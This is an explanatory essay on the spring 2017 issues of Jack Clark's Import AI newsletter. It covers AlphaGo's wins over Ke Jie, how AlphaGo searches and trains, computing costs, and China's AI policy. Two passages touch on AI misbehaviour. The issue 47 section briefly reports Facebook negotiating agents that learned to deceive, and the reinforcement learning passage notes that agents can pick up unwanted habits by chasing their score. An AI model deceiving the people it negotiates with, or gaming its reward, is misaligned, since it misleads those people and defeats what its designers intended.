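# Import AI, April to June 2017: AlphaGo at Wuzhen and China's AI ambitions

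## What was Import AI in the spring of 2017?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence by Jack Clark, a British former technology journalist. In 2017 Clark worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and wrote the newsletter in his spare time. Each issue covered the week's research papers, company announcements and policy news, with his comments. Thirteen issues came out that spring, from Clark's *Import AI Newsletter 36* (2017) on 3 April to his *Import AI* issue 48 (2017) on 26 June. In those weeks AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the world's top-ranked player at Wuzhen in China, and Google researchers published the design that today's chatbots use. In July the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

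### Clark and his readers

Clark earned a degree in English literature and creative writing from the University of East Anglia in 2009, according to a Chinese-language profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). He covered data centres and supercomputers for *The Register*, a British technology news site, before moving in 2014 to Bloomberg, where he turned to AI. His editor there, Alistair Barr, recalled that Clark kept asking to write about AI in 2015, when few people paid attention to it. Clark says that at Bloomberg he was "the world's only neural network reporter".

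Clark sent out the first issue of *Import AI* (2016) on 1 August 2016. The next day he told a colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that he had left Bloomberg and planned to study AI for a few months before looking for work in the field. But on 22 August, in the fourth issue of *Import AI* (2016), he announced that he had joined OpenAI. He said he would be "Strategy and Communications Director", a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world", and that the newsletter would continue.

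Clark probably still had that title in the spring of 2017. His *About* page quotes press articles that use it, without giving their dates, and he was Policy Director by the time he left OpenAI.

No subscriber count for 2017 appears to have survived. The biography on Clark's own page, written before he changed jobs in March 2026, puts the readership at 70,000 a week. ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a more recent biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives more than 100,000. Neither figure is much of a guide to the newsletter's first year.

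The issues give some idea of who read them. In *Import AI Newsletter 39*, Clark asked whether any readers had tried AMD's graphics chips for AI development, a question for engineers. He ran job notices from Harvard and Stanford, and a venture capital firm paid to reach people who might found companies. Miles Brundage, whom Clark called Twitter's "AI paper tsar", mentioned the newsletter in a guide to careers in AI policy.

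The first issues of Clark's *Import AI*, in 2016, were a page or two of single-paragraph items. By the spring of 2017 an item often ran to several paragraphs, and most issues closed with a science fiction story and a section on OpenAI. Clark worked mainly from research papers, but he also asked people questions by email and on Twitter. He worked fast, and an item from July 2017 lists the parts of Baidu's self-driving software as "localization, control, TK, and TK", where TK is the mark journalists leave for a fact they still have to find.

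### The technical background

Clark explained new papers but usually assumed readers knew the basic ideas. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after another simple operation. In issue 4 Clark compared a neural network to plumbing in which liquid rises through layers of vessels joined by pipes, then washes back down, changing the number attached to each vessel on the way.

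During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over many examples. Inference is the use of the trained network, with its weights fixed, on new data. A company may train a network once and then run it billions of times, so the two have separate costs. In an example from Issue 39, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu set the smallest weights to zero during training. The resulting network was about 90 percent smaller and ran two to seven times faster at inference.

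In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a score, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher scores, without being given right answers. The reward function is the rule that determines the scores. Issue 36 describes a humanoid robot, SoftBank's Pepper, that received a reward whenever someone shook its hand and a penalty when it tried for a handshake nobody wanted. Looking at people and waving at them made a handshake more likely, so the robot learned to do both, although the reward function included neither. The same mechanism can produce habits the designers do not want, because the agent favours whatever actions raise its score.

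All of this requires enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does relatively few at a time, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chip makers first developed to draw images in video games, does thousands in parallel. In issue 2 Clark called ordinary processors "a bad fit" for modern AI and GPUs "a bit better, but still not optimal". Google had therefore designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, whose first version only did inference. Clark reported in issue 39 that Google measured it at 15 to 30 times the performance of some graphics cards from around 2015. Its advantage over NVIDIA's latest chips was smaller, between one and ten times. He added that faster inference helps a company serve its users but makes little difference to training.

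### Issue 47 from top to bottom

Clark posted *Import AI Issue 47* on 20 June 2017. It contains fifteen short items, a sponsor's notice, a story and two notes about OpenAI. Its title refers to negotiating agents from Facebook that learned to deceive, a joint safety paper by OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind, and a new release of TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks.

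The Facebook agents come first, followed by a photograph of a small food delivery robot blocking traffic, a sight Clark expected to become much more common. Uber had trained a network on five years of data from American cities to forecast demand for rides. Clark notes that it did far better than the old system on Christmas Day and New Year's Day but only slightly better on lesser holidays, and that it still underestimated some of the sharpest peaks. The last two items are a Harvard job notice and a few words about Amsterdam's research scene from Siraj Raval, who made video courses on AI.

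The sixth item is about a single network that Google had trained simultaneously on image recognition, translation, image captioning, speech recognition and English sentence parsing. Clark predicted that people would collect very large datasets and use them to train single models with "a broad range of discriminative abilities", meaning the ability to tell many kinds of things apart. His forecast holds up well for the following decade, though the resulting models also generate text and images.

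*Attention Is All You Need*, a Google paper, introduced the Transformer. Most translation networks of the time were recurrent, so they read a sentence word by word and carried a running summary forward. Others were convolutional and looked at a few neighbouring words at once. The Transformer instead uses attention. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and blends in information from the others in those proportions. During training, it can do this for all the words in parallel, which suits GPUs and TPUs.

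Clark gave "Attention Is All You Need" a few lines. He reported that it had set a new best result in English-to-German translation with a method "claimed to be significantly simpler than its forebears", and explained that the network had fewer separate ingredients. He wrote that the new layers use "intention", apparently a slip for "attention". He expected such research to yield generic building blocks for larger, composite models, like the Google network in the previous item, and ended with "Watch for collisions!" In the heading, he told readers to pay attention to the paper, but he did not mention it in the issue's title. The paper introduced the Transformer, which became the basis of nearly all large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude.

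The next item is about Vicarious, a startup whose system could keep playing the Atari game Breakout after researchers changed the width of the paddle or moved the blocks. Such changes usually defeat an agent trained on one fixed layout. Clark objected that the researchers had picked out the objects on the screen themselves and fed them to the program. He raised much the same objection to a paper from Maluuba, a Canadian company that Microsoft had recently bought. Maluuba's system scored over a million points at Ms. Pac-Man by dividing the game among many small agents, but people had labelled by hand which things in the game earned a reward and which a penalty. In both cases, he asked how much of the work humans had done beforehand.

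Brundage's career guide comes between those two. After them, Clark noted that, according to TensorFlow's release notes, Google would stop directly supporting GPUs on Macs. He took this as one more sign that "the cloud wins AI", since developers increasingly rented their computing power from large data centres. Two items cover networks small enough for a phone. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported an accuracy of 65.8 percent for its network, against 63.7 percent for a Google network with the same 1.3 million weights. The news ends with a proposal for open reviewing of preprints and a grant of just over half a million dollars to NumPy, a free library for scientific computing.

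The sponsor's notice is from Amplify Partners, a venture firm that invested in young AI and data companies. Below it is "Tech Tales", the science fiction story that Clark wrote for each issue. This one takes place in the Canadian wilderness in 2035. A government surveyor walks to a riverside shrine with twelve bells, one for each colleague who died in a storm that the computer models had underestimated. Cameras film the river, and an algorithm rings the bells as it searches the footage for patterns in the water. One bell is out of time because a spider has spun a web across a lens. The surveyor leaves the web alone and reports that nothing is wrong. Clark lists the technologies that inspired the story, starting with attention.

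The issue ends with "OpenAI Bits&Pieces", which contains a link to a podcast and two sentences on the safety paper, which was about training agents from human judgements. The order of the sections varied between issues, and in Clark's *Import AI Newsletter 40* the OpenAI section comes before the story.

### Reporting on an employer and its rivals

Clark had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid him to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and every week he also chose which of its competitors' results to cover and what to say about them. He did not hide this, and usually put OpenAI's work under a separate heading, where he wrote "we" and "us". In issue 37 he advertised a post at the AI Index, a Stanford project to measure progress in the field, and listed himself among the project's leaders with his OpenAI affiliation. In July he wrote that a new Microsoft research group would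 compete with OpenAI and DeepMind, which he described as both aiming for general intelligence.

Jack Clark disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, but his selection of papers could still have been biased. In issue 47, OpenAI's paper got two sentences at the bottom and a mention in the title, which left out the Transformer. This is weak evidence of bias, because OpenAI wrote its paper with DeepMind, which belonged to Google, and the Transformer paper also came from Google. Still, Clark worked for a competitor of DeepMind, so where his remarks about DeepMind matter, it is worth checking what DeepMind itself published.

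He now has a far larger stake in the industry. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* reported on 11 March 2026 that he had become Anthropic's head of public benefit. In that role he leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic says combines its teams for testing the limits of AI systems, studying their effects on society and tracking their economic impact. 字母榜 reported that *Forbes* put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026.

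Clark still writes the newsletter, now on the publishing platform Substack, where paying subscribers get some essays early. *Import AI 477* (2026), dated 19 October, reprints a lecture he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He argued there that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole. In the introduction he calls himself "both a narrator of what is happening in AI" and an agent behind it.

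In the spring of 2017, DeepMind had more to show than its competitors because of AlphaGo. The program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015, the first time a computer beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one. In April 2017, Clark briefly reported in issue 38 that AlphaGo would play Ke Jie in China in May.

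## How did AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, and what did the newsletter say about computing power?

AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, a town two hours' drive from Shanghai, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Ke was 19 and ranked first in the world, and he would have won $1.5 million by beating the program. He had already lost to it three times online around the New Year, when an account called Master won 60 games in a row against leading professionals. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

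### The three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Ke played black in the first game, so he moved first. He put his second stone on a 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each edge of a corner. Professionals rarely did this so early, but AlphaGo often did. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that Ke was "playing it at its own game".

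Ke lost after 289 moves by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017), he had 13 minutes left of his three hours, while AlphaGo had used only an hour and 29 minutes. AlphaGo had shocked him with a cut, a move that separates the opponent's stones. Ke said no human would have played it, and when he analysed it afterwards he found it very good.

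The game was not as close as the score suggests. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2017) reported that Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the game in English, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, thought Ke never had a real chance.

AlphaGo often won by small margins because its reward in training was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. It therefore learned to choose the moves most likely to win. Suppose one move wins 95 percent of the time, usually by a single point, and another wins 90 percent of the time, usually by 20 points. AlphaGo would choose the first, while a program designed to maximise points would choose the second. When AlphaGo was ahead, it could give up territory in exchange for safety, and its lead would shrink.

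This habit also made AlphaGo's strength hard to express in human terms. At the summit, Silver compared its versions in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start, but warned that these handicaps might not convert directly into human ones. Andy Okun reported from Wuzhen that professionals there had a possible explanation. A copy of AlphaGo that began three stones ahead might play slackly and let its opponent catch up, as AlphaGo had with Ke.

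In the second game Ke played White and resigned after 155 moves. In *Import AI Issue 44*, Clark wrote that Hassabis said AlphaGo had rated many of Ke's moves "near perfect". It rated roughly the first 50 as almost faultless, and Engadget's *Google's AlphaGo is the best Go player in the world* (2017) quotes Hassabis as saying that the first 100 were "the closest we've ever seen anyone play" against the Master version. Ke said that in the middle of the game he had thought he was very close to winning. Hassabis tweeted that Ke had pushed AlphaGo "right to the limit" (Fortune, 2017), though Twitter, like Google's main services, was blocked in China.

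AlphaGo had Black again in the third game, and Ke resigned after 209 moves. The same day, Hassabis and Silver announced that the summit had been AlphaGo's last match event and that its research team would turn to general algorithms for science. They released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, promised a final paper, and said Ke would help with a teaching tool. Shi Yue, a former world champion who saw some of the games in Wuzhen, said they were how he imagined games "from far in the future".

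### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go board has 361 points, and the number of possible continuations grows far too quickly for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network assigned each legal move a probability, as a first guess at how promising it was. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore possible sequences of moves.

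The search builds a tree in which every branch is a move. It starts from the current board position and follows promising branches until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network evaluates that position, the policy network suggests moves from it, and the search updates the average value of every move on the path leading to it. After many repetitions, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most often.

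The program needs a rule for deciding which branch to follow. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one that takes the move with the highest value of Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far and U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

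P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55. Its bonus is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.62. Move B has a probability of 0.1, five visits and an average value of 0.50. Its bonus is 0.1 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, for a total of 0.67, so the search looks at B next. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, and if its average value stays low, the search goes back to A.

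The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul had separate policy and value networks. Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. The program also evaluated positions with rollouts, in which a simpler, faster policy played the game to the end.

By the time of the Wuzhen match, DeepMind had merged the two networks into one with two outputs and made the tree search part of training. The program played against itself, using the search to choose every move. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guesses, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices, as well as to predict who had won. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. In the paper's notation, training reduces (z − v)² − π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the squared gap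 between the actual result z and the predicted result v. The second is large when the network's move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π.

Okun wrote that the version Ke faced, Master, had trained entirely on self-play. This was slightly overstated. According to the later paper, Master started from human games and kept the rollouts and some hand-designed inputs of the Seoul version.

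Silver and colleagues measured the improvement in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Master rated 4,858 and the Seoul version 3,739, so Master would be expected to win more than 99 games in 100 against it. To find the source of these gains, DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games. A newer design, the residual network, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Search made a bigger difference. AlphaGo Zero, Master's successor, rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui.

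### The single TPU board

Clark reported in issue 44 that the AlphaGo in China "ran on a single TPU board" and used a tenth of the computation of its predecessor at inference time. In Wuzhen, DeepMind's Silver likewise spoke of a single TPU machine and a tenfold saving. According to the paper that followed in October, Master played on one machine with four TPUs, while the Seoul version used 48 TPUs across many machines. This twelvefold reduction in chips is close to the tenfold reduction in computation, although a chip count is a rough measure because the chips may differ.

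Clark took the saving as a sign of careful engineering and of "dawning intelligence from greater algorithms". Better hardware also contributed. Google had announced a new TPU the week before the match, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute AlphaGo's growing efficiency to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances". The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs, which a chart in their article shows with a power rating about four times that of the 48 TPUs used in Seoul. Silver and colleagues describe the two programs as similar in most regards, so the change from GPUs to TPUs accounts for much of that first saving.

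Clark was right to specify inference, because a program that plays on one machine may still need a data centre for training. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, thinking for about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about twelve years of thinking time, so roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once. In December, Clark mentioned the 5,000 TPUs used to train the next program, AlphaZero, in the title of issue 72.

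### Is Go a convenient problem?

In issue 45, Clark linked in one sentence to a short post by OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what AlphaGo could do and where it might struggle. Karpathy argued that Go is an unusually convenient problem for a computer, and AlphaGo's design supports his argument. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can work out the result of any move without making it. Both players see the whole board, and luck plays no part. A game ends after a few hundred moves with a clear winner, and the program can play millions of games without damaging anything. A robot in a kitchen has few of these advantages. In issue 47, Clark made the related point that AlphaGo might fail if someone changed the geometry of the board.

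AlphaGo Zero, a later program, used no human games. It started from random moves, overtook the Seoul version after 36 hours, and after three days beat it by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

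*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero received only the rules and reached a superhuman level at both games within 24 hours. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which did not need the rules for its search because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. But all these programs had a clear score to maximize and almost unlimited practice.

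In issue 45, Clark reported on a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the forecast date for a program to beat a human at Go after the same amount of training was 2028. AlphaGo Zero did not meet that test, since it trained on 4.9 million games, more than anyone plays in a lifetime.

Go also gives a program unusually good feedback. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, who had rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, compared it with reinforcement learning for language models. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) before it gets feedback on whether its answer is right, and with simple training methods it is then hard to tell which tokens helped. AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, so the network can learn from each position as well as from the result.

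### ImageNet in one hour

AlphaGo had improved while using fewer chips, but two weeks later Clark wrote about a gain that came from using far more. Under the heading "Compute as AI's strategic fulcrum", he reported in issue 46 that Facebook could train an image classifier in one hour with 256 GPUs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that served as the standard test of image recognition. By Clark's account, the same job took a week or two on a single GPU in 2012.

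Adding GPUs does not automatically make training faster. A network processes one batch of images at a time, averages the corrections computed from those images, and then adjusts its weights once. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. To keep 256 GPUs busy, the Facebook team, led by Priya Goyal, raised the batch size from 256 images to 8,192, or 32 for each GPU. With a batch 32 times larger, the network makes only one adjustment where it used to make 32. If the adjustments stay the same size, it learns too little from each pass through the photographs.

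The team used the linear scaling rule, which raises the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, in this case from 0.1 to 3.2. The rule assumes that the direction changes slowly from step to step, so that 32 small steps end up in about the same place as one step 32 times as long. At the start of training, the weights change fast, so the second small step may go in quite a different direction from the first, and one very long step can ruin the network. Facebook therefore used a warm-up, starting the learning rate at 0.1 and gradually raising it to 3.2.

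In July, Clark quoted a winning team from that year's ImageNet competition that had trained a network in 20 hours on 64 GPUs without a warm-up. Its batches were smaller, at 2,048 images.

Clark's figures show a large saving in time but little saving in computation. One or two weeks on a single GPU is 168 to 336 GPU-hours, and one hour on 256 GPUs is 256 GPU-hours. These totals are not a fair measure of efficiency, because the chips and networks of 2017 were different from those of 2012. Still, researchers who get an answer in an hour can try many more ideas. In issue 45 Clark had quoted François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, as saying that the people who run the most experiments win AI competitions. That speed requires many GPUs, and Clark passed on a remark from Twitter that most people cannot easily get 256 of them.

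Facebook's method was itself a better algorithm, and the extra GPUs would have been much less useful without it. AlphaGo needed less computing power partly because of new chips. Both advances depended on algorithms and hardware together, and a laboratory with plenty of hardware was in the best position to benefit from progress in either.

### What research cost

Specialised chips were one way to make computation cheaper, but Google's first TPU helped only with inference. In issue 39, Clark noted that NVIDIA disputed some of Google's claims about the chip. He did not yet know whether a second TPU existed. The following month, Google announced one that could also train networks. The company offered researchers free use of 1,000 of them. In issue 43, Clark doubted that such giveaways could last.

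The same issue cited a Hacker News user who had spent $5,000 of Google cloud credits in a week and completed only four training runs of an image network on ImageNet, or $1,250 a run, all for one conference paper. The user thought it "really bad from a long-term perspective" if universities could not do research relevant to Google, Facebook or Microsoft. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an academic group with that budget could not have repeated Facebook's experiment many times, however fast each run was.

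Issue 44 reported that the spot price of renting one of Amazon's large GPU servers rose from a baseline of $2 an hour to $144 on 18 and 19 May, around the deadline for NIPS, a leading AI conference. Spot prices are what Amazon charges for spare capacity, and they move with demand. Clark had also heard of researchers looking for GPUs that week, so the deadline is a plausible cause. But he warned that it might not have caused the rise, since prices had also jumped in late April with no AI event to explain it.

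In issue 39, Clark had written that AI development needed vast computing resources and a lot of money and expertise. By default this favoured Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rented out computing power on a large scale, and he expected each to build services around its own preferred AI software. Clark wished that researchers could control "the proverbial means of production for AI" instead, and described two projects that might help them, Morpheo from France and Golem, an international project. Both would let people trade computing power over a shared network and pay in cryptocurrency, but neither was ready. Morpheo's developers called it unstable and planned a first stable release for the spring of 2018.

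Some leading researchers were investing in new chips themselves. In July, Clark reported that Graphcore, a startup designing processors for AI, had raised $30 million. Its backers included Hassabis and three of Clark's colleagues at OpenAI. One of those colleagues, Ilya Sutskever, told Bloomberg that "compute is the lifeblood of AI".

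## What did the newsletter say about China's ambitions, and was it right?

Clark wrote about China in at least eight of the thirteen issues, mostly in short items on a company, a machine or an executive's remark. He thought Chinese companies might become serious competitors in research as well as manufacturing, and they have. He was less reliable on the Chinese government, misdating its censorship of the Wuzhen match and repeating a comparison of spending that did not separate public money from private. His claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" fits the 2016 match in Seoul better than the one in Wuzhen.

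### A reputation for scaling up

Clark (2017), in *Import AI Newsletter 37*, covered a paper by the online retailer Alibaba and University College London on the video game StarCraft. StarCraft players build both an economy and an army, but the researchers worked only on the fighting. Their program controlled several soldiers at once, and a recurrent network passed information between them in both directions so that each could take account of its allies. The soldiers learned to move without colliding, attack from cover, and strike an enemy and then run out of range. Clark thought work like this could improve the reputation of Chinese companies, which were known more for scaling up existing methods than for inventing their own.

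People who knew the Chinese industry described it in similar terms. *The U.S. Is Ahead of China in AI Innovation* (Strumpf, 2017) quoted Andrew Ng, who had just stepped down as Baidu's chief scientist, as saying that China was "very good at taking things to market". Ng's fellow speaker said the United States still led in innovative research.

The reputation was already somewhat out of date. Four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had invented the residual network in 2015, and that design added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating. In July 2017, Chinese teams won two of the three main categories in the last ImageNet competition. Clark reported in issue 52 that the best classifier had an error rate of 2.25 percent, compared with about 15 percent in 2012. Momenta, a Chinese self-driving startup, built it with a researcher at Oxford, using a new component called a squeeze-and-excitation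 block. An image network detects many features, such as edges or fur. The block averages each feature over the whole picture and feeds the averages to a small network, whose output strengthens the features that matter for that picture and weakens the others. Clark warned against reading too much into the win, because many organisations probably entered the competition only when it suited them.

In issue 39, Clark reported that Baidu would give away Apollo, the operating system for its self-driving cars, that summer. It would keep control of the machine learning and maps, which carmakers would access over the internet. He saw this as a way to bring business to Baidu's cloud. Google had considered a similar plan but found that American carmakers did not want to give it control of their software. In issue 41, Clark cited a translated report of a memo in which Baidu's chief, Robin Li, wrote that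 the company's future depended on AI. Clark thought this showed that large technology companies were reorganising around AI outside America too.

### Robots, cameras and state money

Clark (2017), in *Import AI Newsletter 38*, described a video from the delivery company STO Express of a swarm of small robots sorting parcels in a warehouse. The robots could handle 200,000 packages a day and drove themselves to their chargers. Clark compared them to the robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. STO Express told the *South China Morning Post* that the robots had halved its labour costs and raised efficiency by about 30 percent, but these were the company's own figures and it used the robots in only two centres. Clark imagined adding capable arms to such machines so that warehouses needed no people. That has proved difficult, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 412*, described "middling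 success" for an Amazon robot that puts goods on shelves.

The sorting robots came from Hikvision, whose main business is surveillance cameras. A week later, Clark reported that Shenzhen had installed cameras at a pedestrian crossing that recognised people walking against the light and displayed their pictures in public. He took the story from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and added no comment. In July he reported that the face recognition company SenseTime had raised $410 million, and he pointed readers to its software for telling a live face from a photograph. In October 2019 the US government put Hikvision and SenseTime on an export blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Clark had noticed both companies early, but in these items he did not discuss how the state might use their products.

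He paid more attention to industrial policy. Clark wrote in issue 40, under the heading "Capitalism VS State-backed-Capitalism", that China was pouring money, subsidies and legal incentives into its robot makers, while other countries left the matter to the market. He asked which system a startup would prefer. He also quoted John Roemisch, a sales executive at the American arm of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, who told Bloomberg there was "nothing keeping them from coming after our market". Critics said the complex parts in Chinese robots still came from established foreign suppliers. Clark thought this might soon change, because Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, had just bought Kuka, a large German robotics company.

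### The broadcast ban

In issue 44, Clark wrote that "the state cut coverage of the event shortly after the first game began" and linked the shutdown to AlphaGo's strong play. But according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), an AFP news report, the authorities banned live coverage shortly before the first match, in a directive that circulated widely online.

International Business Times quoted the directive from China Digital Times, a California site that publishes leaked censorship orders. The directive forbade all websites to stream the match and told any that had already announced a stream to "immediately withdraw it", an instruction that makes sense only before a game. The ban also covered live text commentary and photographs.

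Several newspapers relied on the same leak, including The Irish Times in *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, so their reports do not independently confirm the wording. There is other evidence for the ban itself. Three journalists told the news site Quartz that they had received oral instructions, and McDonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, reported for the Associated Press that censors had blocked Google's own broadcast. A *New York Times* report, which the American Go Association adapted in *Ke Jie* (2017), describes officials' "conflicted feelings" as they cut off live streams. Some viewers may therefore have lost their stream after play began, as Clark wrote, but the order was given before AlphaGo played, so its play cannot have prompted the order.

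Clark called the reasons "nebulous" and political, which is still fair. Many people online in China suspected the problem was Google. The company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over cyberattacks and censorship, and most of its services remained blocked. Its logos were clearly visible on the streams. Fortune (2017) carried a Reuters story that Google was trying to win Beijing's permission to return, and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of its parent company, watched the first game alongside Chinese officials.

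The evidence gives less support to another possible reason, that the government did not want the public to see a foreign program beat the national champion. Fortune reported that Chinese news outlets and social media covered the match widely, and Ke wrote about it for about 3.5 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. A government trying to hide the defeat would probably have stopped this coverage too, while one that objected to hours of live publicity for Google had less reason to.

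### Scientists and executives

China's internet controls also made research harder. In issue 46, Clark recommended an interview in China's *National Science Review* with Tom Dietterich, a machine learning professor in Oregon. Dietterich called China a leader in deep learning for speech recognition and translation, and expected more from its large investments. He thought communication was the biggest obstacle to greater Chinese influence. Internet connections between China and the rest of the world were often too poor for video calls, so international projects often left Chinese researchers out. Clark added that because countries were starting to use AI as a geopolitical tool, it was crucial for scientists to keep talking across borders.

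The Chinese businessmen Clark quoted were investing heavily in AI but worried about its effects. In issue 40, Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, forecast "much more pain than happiness" over the next 30 years. In issue 48, Ma feared a third world war, arguing that earlier technological revolutions had caused the first two. In the same issue, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's Chinese business, expected AI to destroy mainly low-paid jobs, create unprecedented inequality and perhaps alter the global balance of power. In July, Clark wrote that the Chinese researchers and executives he came across were very optimistic, but with "a certain hardness" underneath, because they knew how much AI might change the economy.

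In issue 45, Clark noted that Asian respondents to the survey of 352 researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task much sooner than North American respondents did. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree. The median forecast was 28 years for those who had studied in China and 76 years for those who had studied in the United States.

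### Who was spending more?

Clark made his most important claim about China in one sentence of issue 44, writing that American and European investments in AI were falling or levelling off while China's government was "ramping up spending", partly in response to events like AlphaGo. He credited *The New York Times*, which had published Paul Mozur and John Markoff's article "Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?" on 27 May, the day of AlphaGo's last game.

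He did not say whether the American and European investments were public or private. He had some basis for what he said about the United States if he meant public money. Mozur and Markoff reported that the White House wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's spending on intelligent systems by a tenth, to about $175 million. This was only a proposal, and in March 2018 Congress increased the foundation's budget. The evidence for Europe was mixed even within the newsletter, where Siraj Raval told Clark in issue 47 that the French, German and Dutch governments were investing heavily in technology research.

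Private investment in the United States was growing. In issue 44, Clark reported that Google had launched a fund that would invest between $1 million and $10 million at a time in AI startups. Companies were also investing across borders. Volkswagen had just led a $180 million investment in Mobvoi, a Chinese speech recognition startup that Google had backed in 2015.

China did move ahead of the United States that year on one measure, private funding for AI startups. The research firm CB Insights calculated that Chinese companies received 48 percent of the worldwide total in 2017, and American companies 38 percent. A few deals as large as SenseTime's can change these shares considerably. The figures also leave out what Google, Microsoft and Facebook spent on their own laboratories.

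No one has measured China's public spending well enough to settle the comparison. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI policy, said in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on Examining AI Development Between the United States and China* that most attempts had been too uncertain to show which country spent more on AI research and development. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, put the Chinese government's spending in 2018 at between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. Clark was probably right that the Chinese government's spending was rising, but he had no good evidence that overall American investment was not.

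### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

On 24 July 2017, in issue 52, Clark wrote that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment" and had helped provoke the Chinese government's new AI strategy. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the shock led the United States to found NASA and spend far more on science. Clark contrasted China's new strategy with the United States, which he said kept cutting its science funding.

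The State Council, China's cabinet, had published that strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, four days earlier. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to produce more than one trillion yuan a year, or about $150 billion. Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) gives nearly the same sum but places it "in the next few years". Others have mistaken the target for government spending, an error that Ding corrected in the Asia Experts Forum interview.

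The best evidence for Clark's claim comes from people close to the government. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI said AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found that its strategists had also paid close attention to the Seoul match. Kai-Fu Lee later made the comparison famous in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), but he applied it to Ke's defeat.

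The dates make Lee's version hard to accept. The plan is dated 8 July, six weeks after the last game in Wuzhen, which is very little time to draft a national strategy and get many ministries to agree to it. Mozur and Markoff had also reported during the summit that a large new AI programme was on the way. The games may have drawn attention to the plan, but they can hardly have caused it.

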